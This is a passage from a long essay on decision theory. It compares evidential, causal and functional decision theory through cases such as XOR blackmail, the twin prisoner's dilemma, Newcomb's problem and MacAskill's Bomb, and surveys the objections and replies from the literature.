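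Jeffrey preferred to amend the theory. He required that a choice be ratifiable, which Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains informally as "optimal if chosen". The idea relies on a gap between choosing an act and carrying it out, since the agent could always fail to do what she has chosen. In the procedure described in the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the agent supposes in turn that she has chosen each act and asks whether another would then be better. She rejects every act for which the answer is yes and takes the best of the rest. If she has chosen to abstain, the choice has already given her the good news about the lesion, and smoking would add $1,000 without making that news any worse. Abstaining is therefore not ratifiable, but smoking is.

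These repairs are a problem for an evidentialist because they also change the verdict on the twin case. Suppose the agent has chosen to cooperate, so her twin has too. With the smaller payoffs, she would get 3 rather than 2 if she slipped and defected, so cooperating is not ratifiable. Defecting is ratifiable, because if both had chosen to defect and she slipped and cooperated, she would get 0 rather than 1. The tickle defence has a similar effect, since an agent who already knows how she and her twin reason learns nothing about her twin from her own act. As Yudkowsky and Soares note, either repair makes EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

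*Egan and Agents* proposes another amendment with the same drawback. The agent identifies any fact that correlates with her act but does not causally depend on it, and gives that fact the same probability under every option. She would then smoke and refuse to pay the predictor, but also defect against her twin.

Jeffrey himself retreated from ratification after critics challenged the assumption that knowing one's choice removes every misleading correlation. Soares and Fallenstein call attempts to fix EDT by letting the agent reconsider "largely unsuccessful to date".

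### Whether the repairs stop EDT from paying

Yudkowsky and Soares go further and argue that neither repair helps with the letter. They say the tickle defence fails because the letter problem, unlike the lesion problem, doesn't depend on the agent's ignorance of her own desires. Ratification fails because she still wants to pay when she knows she will. She would refuse only if she gave paying a probability of zero, because then she couldn't condition on it. They agree with Joyce that a theory deserves little credit if somebody else has to work out the right act and convince the agent that she will do it.

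Yudkowsky and Soares's claim about ratification depends on what the predictor foresees. If it foresees the agent's final behaviour, slips included, then a letter followed by a refusal always means termites, whatever she had chosen to do. Paying is then the only ratifiable act, and they are right. But if the predictor foresees only her choice, an agent who has received the letter and chosen to pay knows that her house is sound and that she would save $1,000 if she slipped and kept the money. Refusing is then ratifiable and paying is not. The wording of the letter, which is about whether she is "going to pay", favours the first reading. However, ratification leads to two-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if the predictor there doesn't foresee slips, so Yudkowsky and Soares seem to treat the two cases differently.

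Philosophers also disagree about whether self-knowledge can bring EDT into agreement with CDT. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, studies models of deliberation in Newcomb's problem and argues that, when deliberation is adequately understood, introspection can break the correlation between acts and states, so that EDT agrees with CDT. If his argument carries over to the letter, an EDT agent who deliberates properly will refuse to pay. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* objects that the reconciliation needs further, questionable assumptions. Some evidentialists also reject this kind of defence. Ahmed argued in *Causation and Decision* (2010) that tickle-style defences make EDT unacceptably unstable in cases where the right act is obvious.

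EDT can even run into trouble when an agent is too sure of what she will do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an agent who can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, and she would expect to end up $900 poorer. So she takes the $1, and her belief about the $100 is accurate because she only ever takes it when a ray has hit her.

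Frank Ramsey, one of the founders of decision theory, held that a deliberating agent must not treat the acts she is considering as evidence about her past. Schwarz points out that if this is right, even EDT takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. It would also refuse to pay the predictor, since any termites were there before the letter. But the agent would defect against her twin too, because whatever made them alike is in her past, and she could not treat her choice as evidence about it. Ahmed rejects Ramsey's principle, which is hard to reconcile with Ahmed's own view that choices have causes like everything else.

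### Before and after the letter

An EDT agent who has heard the rumour but doesn't yet know whether a letter has come would rather be someone who refuses. Suppose again that the predictor is perfect and the chance of termites is 1%. If she would pay on receiving a letter, she expects to lose 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $10,990. If she would refuse, she expects to lose $10,000. At this stage her willingness to pay is no evidence about termites, so she would spend up to $990 on a contract that bound her to refuse. She would do so even if the letter might already have arrived, provided she hadn't looked.

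If an evidential agent finds the letter and has no contract forbidding her to pay, she pays. If she has such a contract, she would now pay up to $999,000 to get out of it and send the predictor the money. Her preferences are the same as before, and she has learned only that the letter came.

She could also protect herself by having a neighbour burn her post before she sees it, which would be worth the same $990 to her. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only for someone who would see it there and still leave the $1,000 in the first. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, so the predictor almost always leaves the second box empty for her, and she would pay to be blindfolded before she could see inside.

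In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, CDT also changes its recommendation over time, favouring cooperation before the program is copied and defection afterwards. An EDT program cooperates at both times, because its choice remains evidence about its copy's choice.

### Updateless EDT

One way to remove EDT's conflict is to make the theory updateless. The agent considers policies, which are rules for what to do after each possible observation. She evaluates each policy by conditioning on it with the beliefs she had before she observed anything, then follows the best one. Paying has an expected cost of $10,990 and refusing has an expected cost of $10,000, so an updateless EDT agent refuses. She still cooperates with her twin, since that decision involves no observation.

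But updatelessness gives up much of what made EDT attractive, the idea that an agent should use all the evidence she has. An updateless agent deliberately ignores some of it. If the predictor is perfect and she has received the letter, she is certain that her house is infested if she refuses to pay and sound if she pays, yet she refuses. When she can see that both transparent boxes are full, she still leaves the $1,000 behind.

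The theory also has to specify which earlier beliefs count, since the agent's beliefs just before the letter, before the rumour, or before she knew anything about herself can favour different policies. Updatelessness also doesn't solve the smoking lesion problem. An agent can avoid the correlation between paying and termites by reasoning from her earlier beliefs, because the letter creates that correlation. But the correlation between smoking and cancer is there from the beginning, so she still needs something like the tickle defence.

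Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, describes how EDT can move in this direction without adopting a new rule. As in the similar defence of CDT, the agent may be the predictor's simulation. Her reasoning becomes "more updateless" because she no longer knows whether she is the simulation or the real agent.

Whether this is enough to make her refuse depends on how she reasons about her own existence. Suppose that the predictor is perfect and always runs a simulation in which she reads the letter, and that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. She might conclude from the letter only that someone in her position has read one. That is true whether or not there are termites, so the chance of termites stays at 1% whatever she does, and she refuses. Or she might think she is twice as likely to be in a situation with two readers as in an equally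 probable one with a single reader. If she pays, there are two readers when the house is sound and one when it is infested, so the chance of termites is 0.5%. If she refuses, the reader counts are reversed and the chance is about 2%. The difference is worth almost $15,000 to her, so she pays.

The same uncertainty works better with transparent boxes, where it "seems to do the trick unambiguously", according to *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. With a perfect predictor, the real agent gets the million if and only if she leaves the $1,000, however many readers or viewers one counts.

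### Other replies

An evidentialist who keeps the original theory can question the example. A comment on Treutlein's post, *Anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem*, compares blackmail to a violent attack and points out that someone could attack the followers of any decision theory. The comparison isn't very convincing here, because the predictor cares only about whether the agent would pay, not which theory she follows.

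An agent who follows EDT needs surprisingly little trust in the letter to pay. In real life it would look like a scam, and believing it means trusting both the sender's honesty and the sender's forecasts. But suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance that the sender is an honest, perfect predictor and a 95% chance that the sender is a swindler who posts the same letter to everybody. With a 1% prior chance of termites, she expects to lose about $10,505 if she pays and $10,521 if she refuses, so she still pays. She would refuse only if she were almost certain the letter was a scam. Soares and Fallenstein's researcher, who can read the program's code, would be easier to believe than a stranger writing to a homeowner.

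The remaining option is to accept that the agent should pay. Once a perfect predictor has sent the letter, she either pays $1,000 and has a sound house or pays nothing and has an infested one. An evidentialist can say that anyone who knew this should want to be in the first situation. Critics answer by comparing what payers and refusers lose over all the occasions on which a letter might come. But the evidentialist treats the two problems consistently. She cooperates because that is a sign that her twin cooperates, and she pays because that is a sign that she has no termites. Someone who wants to cooperate with the twin but refuse the letter needs a reason to treat a twin's choice differently from termites, since the agent's act causes neither.

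## The functional view: cooperate with the twin, refuse the letter

FDT offers such a reason. The twin reaches her choice by the same calculation as the agent, but that calculation plays no part in whether there are termites. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as the successor to Yudkowsky's "timeless decision theory" of 2010 and a generalization of "updateless decision theory", which Wei Dai proposed in 2009.

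### Subjunctive dependence

A mathematical function assigns exactly one output to each input. Addition, for example, assigns 7336 to the pair 6288 and 1048. FDT treats an agent's way of making decisions as a function whose inputs are her beliefs, goals and observations and whose output is an act. People and machines in different places can compute the same function, and if none of them makes a mistake, they all get the same output from the same input.

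Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, we can be almost sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. All the calculators on Earth go back to the same few inventions, but they don't need this common cause to agree. A calculator built on the opposite side of the universe, by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves, would also show 7336. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it.

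The two systems can be quite different. A defence of the theory, *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, gives the example of someone who predicts that a calculator will answer 76 to 34 + 42. The prediction and the display both depend on addition. Similarly, if a predictor has an accurate model of an agent, the forecast and the agent's act both depend on her decision function.

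Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator shows, what she writes depends on its output both causally and subjunctively. Correlation alone isn't enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the scribe's calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If she had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

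### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT's rule in the same form as the rules for EDT and CDT:

FDT: choose the act with the highest E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = act)).

FDT(P, G, x) is the output of the agent's decision function given her probabilities P, her graph G of what depends on what, and her observations x. Soares and Levinstein sum up the rule as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action."

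A CDT agent intervenes on the node for her physical act, while an FDT agent intervenes on a node for the output of her decision function. That node has arrows to her act and to anything else that depends on the same output, such as a twin's act or a predictor's forecast. She then recomputes everything downstream, as a CDT agent would.

The theories also treat observations differently. A CDT agent first updates her beliefs on what she has seen and then intervenes. An FDT agent uses the observation to pick out which node to intervene on. If she has received a letter, she sets the function's output for the input "letter"; otherwise, she sets its output for "no letter". She doesn't hold the observation fixed while comparing her options, so she can conclude that she would have seen something else if the output had been different. This makes FDT an updateless theory. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer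 a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy at once, but they think the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

In this formula, the agent's model of the world contains a variable for the output of a function that takes the same model as input. This need not be circular, because she can include the variable without knowing its value, and the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

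A bigger difficulty is constructing the graph. Pearl worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has worked out how to infer logical ones. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for the theory. In simple cases they draw the graph by hand.

### Cooperating with the twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the graph has one node for the function's output, with arrows to the agent's act and to her twin's. Yudkowsky and Soares call their FDT agent Fiona. She cooperates, because setting the output to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate and gets her $1,000,000, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect and gets her only $1,000. She doesn't consider outcomes in which the players choose differently, because no setting of the node produces them.

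Fiona is now almost certain that her twin will cooperate, but she still doesn't defect to collect an extra $1,000. To work out what would happen if she defected, she supposes that her decision function outputs "defect", and on that supposition her twin defects too. She thinks it is a mistake to imagine her own act changing while the function behind it stays the same. She doesn't believe that a signal passes between the rooms or travels back in time. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same explanation for Newcomb's problem.

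Fiona gets the same figures as an EDT agent, but only because the correlation here comes from a shared function. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't compute anything about her decision, so she treats the chance of cancer as the same whether or not she smokes, and she smokes. Updateless EDT gives the same verdicts as FDT in both main dilemmas, but it can't handle the lesion in this way.

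### Refusing the letter

In XOR blackmail, the function's output for the input "letter" affects what Fiona would do with a letter and what the predictor forecasts, and therefore whether a letter comes. No arrow leads from the output to the termites. Let q be the probability of termites before any letter arrives, and suppose that the predictor is perfect. Her expected losses are:

- Pay: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000
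- Refuse: q × $1,000,000

Paying costs an extra $1,000 × (1 − q), because someone who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound. If q is 1%, this comes to $990, which is also what an EDT agent would spend beforehand on a contract to refuse. Soares and Levinstein reach the same verdict with a slightly different calculation, in which paying costs $1,000 whether or not there are termites. But a perfect predictor would never send the letter to someone who has termites and would pay, so she wouldn't lose the $1,000 in that case.

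The predictor's accuracy does not change the verdict either. If the predictor is right 99% of the time and the chance of termites is 1%, a person who would pay receives the letter about 98% of the time, so her policy costs her about $980 on average. At any other accuracy, the policy would still cost her money and would never protect the house.

Carl, the CDT agent, also refuses, but he takes the letter as given when he imagines paying, so he has to imagine that a perfect predictor made a mistake. Fiona doesn't have to, because she doesn't take the letter as given. If she refuses and her house has termites, she will say that had she paid, the letter would never have come, but the house would still have had termites.

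*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, a 2026 essay in defence of FDT, describes a variant called OR Blackmail. The agent is 50% sure that she has termites, which would cost her $100,000. An honest predictor emails everyone who has termites, would pay $1,000 in response to the email, or both. If she receives the email and refuses to pay, she must have termites. If she pays, her chance of having termites is still 50%, because she would have received the email with or without them. An EDT agent pays, because her expected loss is $51,000 if she pays and a certain $100,000 if she refuses. An FDT agent refuses, because a policy of paying costs $1,000 every time and has no effect on termites.

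Under FDT, refusing the letter requires much weaker assumptions than cooperating with the twin. To refuse, Fiona only has to believe that termites don't depend on her decision function, which almost nobody would dispute, but to cooperate she has to believe that her twin's choice does. Most of the technical objections to FDT concern this kind of dependence, so they weaken its case for cooperating much more than its case for refusing.

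### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

A function's output for a given input couldn't have been different. If Fiona's function outputs "cooperate", then supposing it outputs "defect" is like supposing that 6288 and 1048 add up to 3159. Philosophers call a statement about what would follow from something impossible a counterpossible. FDT relies on counterpossibles to evaluate every option except the one the agent takes, and there is no accepted theory of which counterpossibles are true. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "main drawback" of FDT compared with CDT.

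Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, explains why it is a serious problem. In mathematics, anything follows from a false statement. By that standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

He also doubts that the agent's probabilities would remain coherent. She presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic while she supposes that her function has a different output, but basic arithmetic may entail that it doesn't. And he asks whether the function, if it gave a different answer in this problem, would also give different answers in others. If so, FDT might recommend an act because of what a different act would achieve in some unrelated decision.

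Yudkowsky and Soares reply that mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. A comment on a LessWrong copy of a 2026 critique of FDT shows how this might work for the twins. The agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one, and their programs are written in languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. The agent assumes that FDT outputs "cooperate" in her situation. She can then prove that swapping the colours and translating the program don't change the output, so her twin cooperates too. If she assumes "defect", the same proof shows that her twin defects. Each step is ordinary deduction from an assumption she can't yet rule out.

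This answers Schwarz's first worry only as long as the agent doesn't know what she will do. If a program has already proved that it will cooperate, assuming that it defects contradicts what it has proved, so once again anything follows. Abram Demski, who has worked on such theories and sympathizes with FDT, acknowledges that programs that "can prove too much about their own actions" cause big problems, though he was writing about applying EDT to them.

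The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that the problem is rarer and more tractable than critics think. It arises only if the agent is certain which function she uses, and most people aren't. When someone who is uncertain asks what would happen if her decision procedure recommended cooperating, "her decision procedure" can mean whichever procedure she has. She could have had a different one, so what she is supposing is possible. But an artificial agent that can read its own source code may be certain of its function, and FDT's inventors had such agents in mind.

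For those agents, Kocurek points to several existing accounts of counterpossibles. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the usual theory of "what if" statements, and others extend causal graphs to include mathematical facts. Kocurek favours treating an impossible supposition as a shift in what its words mean, which lets someone explore it without imagining an impossible world. This also answers Schwarz's worry about probability, because the agent's probabilities can obey the standard rules as stated in our terms, even if she supposes something contradictory in hers. Kocurek, who is a causal decision theorist, concludes that the problem is solvable but concedes that the best solution is still an open question.

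I think Kocurek's proposal for people works better for predictors than for twins. If I had used a different procedure, a predictor who studied me would have studied that procedure instead, and the forecast would have changed. But a twin who arrived at my actual procedure independently might still have used it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar proposal, in which the agent imagines using a different function, because she would also have to imagine everyone who predicts her actual function behaving as if her function were the new one, which brings back the original difficulty.

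### Whether two systems compute the same function

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. He describes a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. Perhaps it works out each sum and then reverses the sign. Or perhaps people in that country use the minus sign to mark positive numbers, in which case it computes the same function as ours. MacAskill says the two calculators are just physical objects, and which function each computes depends on how we interpret its display.

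If he is right, it is also a matter of interpretation whether a predictor's simulation runs the same function as the agent, and FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice. Under loose standards of interpretation, some process in the US economy might also happen to match the agent's decision function step by step, and she would then have to imagine the economy changing whenever she considered a different act.

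A defender could reply that the relabelling is harmless. The same LessWrong comment suggests testing whether knowing one system's output would help you work out the other's. The two calculators pass, because anyone who knows what one shows can add or remove a minus sign to get what the other shows. The test would be useless for sums whose answers you already know, but an agent who is still deliberating doesn't yet know her own output. The test seems good enough for exact copies of a program on similar machines. It is less helpful for systems that are merely similar, since one system's output can be informative about another's for reasons that FDT is supposed to ignore.

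The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) develops this point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the critique that prompted the LessWrong comment. Suppose a predictor runs a program similar but not identical to the agent's. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's program would have given a different output if the agent's had. The obvious repair is to ask what the agent would expect the predictor's program to do if she learned her own program's output. But that makes FDT a form of updateless EDT and brings back the smoking lesion problem. FDT therefore needs a measure of similarity between programs that isn't just a correlation between their outputs. Soares and Levinstein agree that FDT needs a theory of similarity and that nobody has a full one.

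MacAskill also points out that many predictors don't run anything like the agent's decision function. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people come from. FDT would treat the link between nationality and choice as mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Demski suggested that FDT's supporters could accept this verdict, but MacAskill thinks the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because people who favour one box don't usually care how the predictor works.

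His related objection is that FDT's advice must change abruptly. In a series of cases that starts with a simple physical process and ends with a sophisticated predictor, some tiny change must turn the process into something that computes the agent's function, and FDT must then switch from recommending two boxes to recommending one.

### Pragmatic FDT

In 2026 a defender of FDT who has published academic work in decision theory responded to these objections with a version called pragmatic FDT. It starts from CDT and departs from it only when the agent has found a match between her own decision process and some other process that she can test and use. She proceeds in four steps:

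1. She works out what CDT recommends and how much she expects to get from it.
2. She looks for matches between her decision process and other processes in the world. A match is a way of relabelling inputs and outputs that turns one process into the other.
3. For each likely match, she finds the best policy on the assumption that her choice also sets what the other process does. She weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes that otherwise the world behaves as CDT expects.
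4. If the best of these policies beats the CDT option, she adopts it. If none does, she follows CDT.

The agent looks for matches by ordinary means. She can check whether two machines run the same code, or test two programs on many inputs and search for one that gives different outputs. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can examine their record and run randomized trials to see whether the predictions track her decisions or only something correlated with them.

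Suppose she is playing against a possible twin, with payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, and expects the other player to defect if there is no match. According to CDT, defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating is worth 2m, where m is the probability of a match, so she cooperates when m is above 50%. With the million-dollar payoffs, she cooperates when m is above 0.1%. In XOR blackmail, CDT already recommends refusing, and the match with the predictor's model doesn't make paying a better option, so she refuses.

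Pragmatic FDT handles the calculators well. They match once we relabel the minus signs, and it doesn't matter what either of them "really" computes. The agent also doesn't need to worry about the US economy unless someone finds a match that she can use, and nobody has. Pragmatic FDT's advice can still change abruptly, but it does so at the point where a usable match becomes likely enough to act on. Every theory of expected utility has such thresholds, including EDT, whose advice switches from defection to cooperation at a particular match rate.

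The procedure is less successful with counterpossibles. The agent no longer has to work out what would follow from a mathematical falsehood, because the third step specifies what to assume. But a causal theorist will ask why she should assume that her choice determines her twin's when she knows that it doesn't cause her twin's choice. The procedure provides a method of calculation but no justification for it. It also depends heavily on the agent's skill, since two agents in the same situation may find different matches and make different choices.

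### Harsh verdicts in single cases

Other critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that FDT gives clear advice, but object to the advice. In Schwarz's example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and you will never be in such a situation again. FDT tells you to refuse, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this is irrelevant because you are already being blackmailed.

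Another of Schwarz's cases, Procreation, has no blackmailer or predictor. A man knows having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have existed, and he would rather exist and be miserable than not exist. So under FDT he should have children, although he already exists and his choice can't change that. Schwarz says FDT agents have much worse lives in this case than CDT agents.

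MacAskill's Bomb is the best-known case of this kind. You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it, you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago ran a simulation of you to see which box you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation chose Right, and otherwise put nothing there. She makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted you would take Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

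Under CDT and EDT, you should pay the $100. According to MacAskill, under FDT you should take Left and burn. If your decision function outputs "Left", the simulation almost certainly chose Left too, so there is no bomb and you save $100. He objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the best option when you know exactly what each one will bring.

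Whether FDT recommends Left depends on the predictor's error rate and how much you value your life. If a policy of taking Left leads to death with probability e, it is better than paying only if e times the value of your life is less than about $100. At MacAskill's error rate, FDT would recommend paying only if you valued your life at more than $100 trillion trillion. If you valued it at $10 million, FDT would recommend paying once the predictor erred more than about once in 100,000 cases.

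A comment on MacAskill's post points out that the story leaves out what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty box on the left, it would have taken that box, since doing so was free and safe. You could then be looking at a bomb only because the predictor had made a mistake. Your response to the bomb would not have influenced the prediction, so FDT would recommend paying. The harsh verdict follows only if the simulation also saw a bomb. *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what you would do in both situations and plant a bomb if you would take Right in either. It accepts that FDT then recommends taking Left.

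Defenders mostly accept the verdict and argue that critics are judging the wrong thing. Demski says you should evaluate a choice by the probabilities that held before you saw the bomb, since the case implies that things could have gone differently. MacAskill replies that this standard gives silly results elsewhere. Suppose you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches, but you have since tasted both and found you prefer hummus. By your earlier beliefs, avocado looks better. Demski answers that the best policy by those earlier beliefs was to eat whichever you turned out to like, so you should have the hummus. This resolves the sandwich case but not Bomb, where the best policy by your earlier beliefs still has you burn.

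*A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems* argues that the other theories have drawbacks of the same kind. It uses a case by the philosopher Jack Spencer in which an agent must take one of three boxes. Box 3 always contains $40. If a very accurate predictor expects her to take Box 3, it puts $50 in each of Boxes 1 and 2. Otherwise, it puts nothing in the box it expects her to take and $100 in the other. Boxes 1 and 2 always hold $100 between them, so a CDT agent always expects at least $50 from one of them. She therefore never takes Box 3 and almost always gets nothing.

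Now suppose she can choose between this game and a sure $10, and that the predictor makes the forecast only after she has decided to play. She knows that she would end up with nothing, so she takes the $10, although she could have walked in and taken the $40. The essay shows that, given some modest assumptions, any theory must do one of three things:

- sometimes accept a sure outcome when another option would have let the agent secure a better one, as CDT does here;
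- sometimes rank an act lower although it is better in every state that the agent can't influence, as EDT does in Newcomb's problem;
- sometimes choose an act that is certain to turn out worse, as FDT does in Bomb.

This weakens the claim that Bomb alone refutes FDT, because each theory gives up a principle that sounds obvious. It doesn't show that the principles are equally important, and many people will find it easier to forgo $30 than to burn to death. The essay also concedes that someone willing to choose a certain loss need not adopt FDT. The philosopher David Gauthier held that you should keep to a beneficial plan unless doing so would leave you worse off than if you had never made one. On his view, you take one box when both are transparent, but pay the $100 in Bomb.

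Others suggest that the two sides are answering different questions. MacAskill thinks we should evaluate acts and characters separately, as causal theorists do when they recommend a disposition to take one box but still consider two-boxing the rational act. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes reading theories like FDT as theories about commitment. The pragmatic FDT proposal compares Bomb to a company with a policy of never paying to recover stolen data. Criminals who can foresee the refusal usually leave the company alone, and when one attacks by mistake, the company takes the loss. But a company that still has customers and rivals to impress has an obvious reason to keep its word. In Bomb, MacAskill removes such reasons by making you the last person in the universe.

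### How philosophers have received the theory

Few academic philosophers have been persuaded by FDT. Schwarz recommended that the journal let Yudkowsky and Soares resubmit their paper after major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He says the main problem was a lack of clarity and accuracy, not that they were outsiders or that he disagreed with them. He also complained that they hadn't mentioned similar theories by Gauthier and Justin Fisher. Soares and Levinstein's paper did appear in a leading journal. Bentham's Bulldog at first counted Levinstein as the only academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, but then corrected the number to "literally zero".

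Defenders dispute the count of specialists who accept FDT. The person who proposed pragmatic FDT claims to be an exception, though "just barely" an academic decision theorist. One LessWrong commenter says that many accomplished philosophers now work at AI companies and independent research organizations, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT, but doesn't name any. Bentham's Bulldog takes the specialists' rejection as strong evidence against the theory, especially since beginners often find it attractive. The specialists' opinion deserves weight, but MacAskill noted in 2019 that academic decision theorists had published very little about FDT, which means that much of the evidence for their rejection is a lack of publications.

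## Does a lower payoff show that a theory is wrong?

Supporters of FDT often defend it by pointing out that its followers end up richer than CDT agents in the twin case and lose less to the letter-writer than EDT agents do. Evidentialists were using this kind of argument against CDT decades before FDT existed. Lewis reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart.

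### Riches for the irrational

Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. The opaque box was already empty when they chose, and they took all the money there was. They are poor because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Joyce gives much the same reply. On this view, a defector in the twin case never had a chance of the million, because her twin was going to defect, and she would have got nothing by cooperating.

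Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks Newcomb's predictor does not reward people *for* irrationality. The predictor rewards anyone he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. Greene thinks causal theorists should accept, without blaming the predictor, that rational agents end up worse off.

Lewis didn't expect his reply to convert anyone. He concluded that one-boxers need not even agree that a good predictor can reward irrationality. A predictor might promise a million to anyone he expects to make whichever choice is irrational by EDT's standard. But if the agent believes him, making that choice is evidence that she will get the million, so EDT recommends it. The choice would then be both rational and irrational by EDT's standard, which is impossible. An EDT agent therefore never expects, as she chooses, that the option she is rejecting would leave her richer.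 Lewis called this a standoff. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, agrees that the argument doesn't resolve the dispute over CDT.

Lewis's proof applies only to the moment of choice. Before she opens her mail, an EDT agent can see that agents who pay lose more than agents who refuse. A comparison of payoffs therefore depends on when we count them and which agents we include.

### A thousand homeowners

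Suppose 1,000 homeowners have heard the termite rumour, 10 of them have infested houses, and the predictor is perfect. If all are payers, the 990 with sound houses get letters and lose $1,000 each, while the other 10 get no letter and lose $1,000,000 each, for a total loss of $10,990,000. If all are refusers, the 10 with infested houses get letters and lose $1,000,000 each, and nobody else loses anything. The total loss is then $10,000,000, which is $990,000 less.

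If we count only people who receive a letter, however, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. This difference doesn't come from paying, which saves no houses. Ten houses are infested either way, but when everyone is a payer, the predictor doesn't write to the owners of those houses, so they aren't counted. Similarly, a hospital that admitted only healthy people would have a high survival rate.

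We can also sort the homeowners by the state of their houses. Among those with sound houses, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose nothing. Everyone with termites loses $1,000,000, so refusers do at least as well as payers in both groups.

Sorting changes the result for the twins too. Suppose the twins make the same choice 99% of the time. Cooperators then average $990,000 and defectors average $11,000. But if we sort people by what their twins did, defectors are $1,000 ahead in both groups, as the dominance argument implies. Defectors still average less overall because only 1% of them have a twin who cooperates, compared with 99% of cooperators.

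Each theory therefore wins on one way of counting:

| Whom we compare | Who does better with the twin? | Who does better with the letter? | Which theory agrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with or without a letter | Cooperators | Refusers | FDT |
| Only people who face the choice and have the same evidence | Cooperators | Payers | EDT |
| Only people in the same circumstances (same choice by the twin, same state of the house) | Defectors | Refusers | CDT |

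Anyone who says that the right theory is the one whose followers win has to say which row of the table they mean, and the choice of row already favours one of the theories. The table still suggests that refusing to pay in the letter case is better supported than either choice in the twin case, because payers come out ahead only when we leave out most of the people the policy affects.

### Equal opportunities

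Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends the causal theorist's way of comparing payoffs with a case called Bluecomb. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and usually gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and usually gets $1,000. Blue is richer but has wasted $1,000 every month, while Green couldn't have done any better. Wells argues that if Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, one-boxers likewise owe their wealth to a feature of their brains that brings them better opportunities.

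An evidentialist can reply that the cases differ in what the agent knows. In Bluecomb, Green already knows the colour of her eyes, so she would learn nothing new from one-boxing. Wells acknowledges that EDT also recommends taking both boxes there. In Newcomb's problem, she doesn't know what the scan showed, and her choice is evidence about it.

Wells accepts some arguments from winnings. If a fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, people who take the box for free will do better than people who pay $3,000 for it, and this shows that they chose more sensibly, because both groups had the same opportunities. By that standard, comparing all 1,000 homeowners is fair, because termites are equally common among payers and refusers, but comparing cooperators with defectors is unfair, because cooperators usually meet cooperative twins. A causal theorist can therefore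 consistently treat winnings as evidence against paying the predictor but not as evidence against defecting.

Wells also constructs a case in which EDT agents end up poorer although everyone has the same opportunities. It uses the same box, which the agent may take for free or buy for $3,000. A predictor has forecast which she will do and set a light accordingly:

- If the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, the light is on.
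- If it holds the bill and he expects her to buy it, the light is off.
- Otherwise he tosses a coin to decide.

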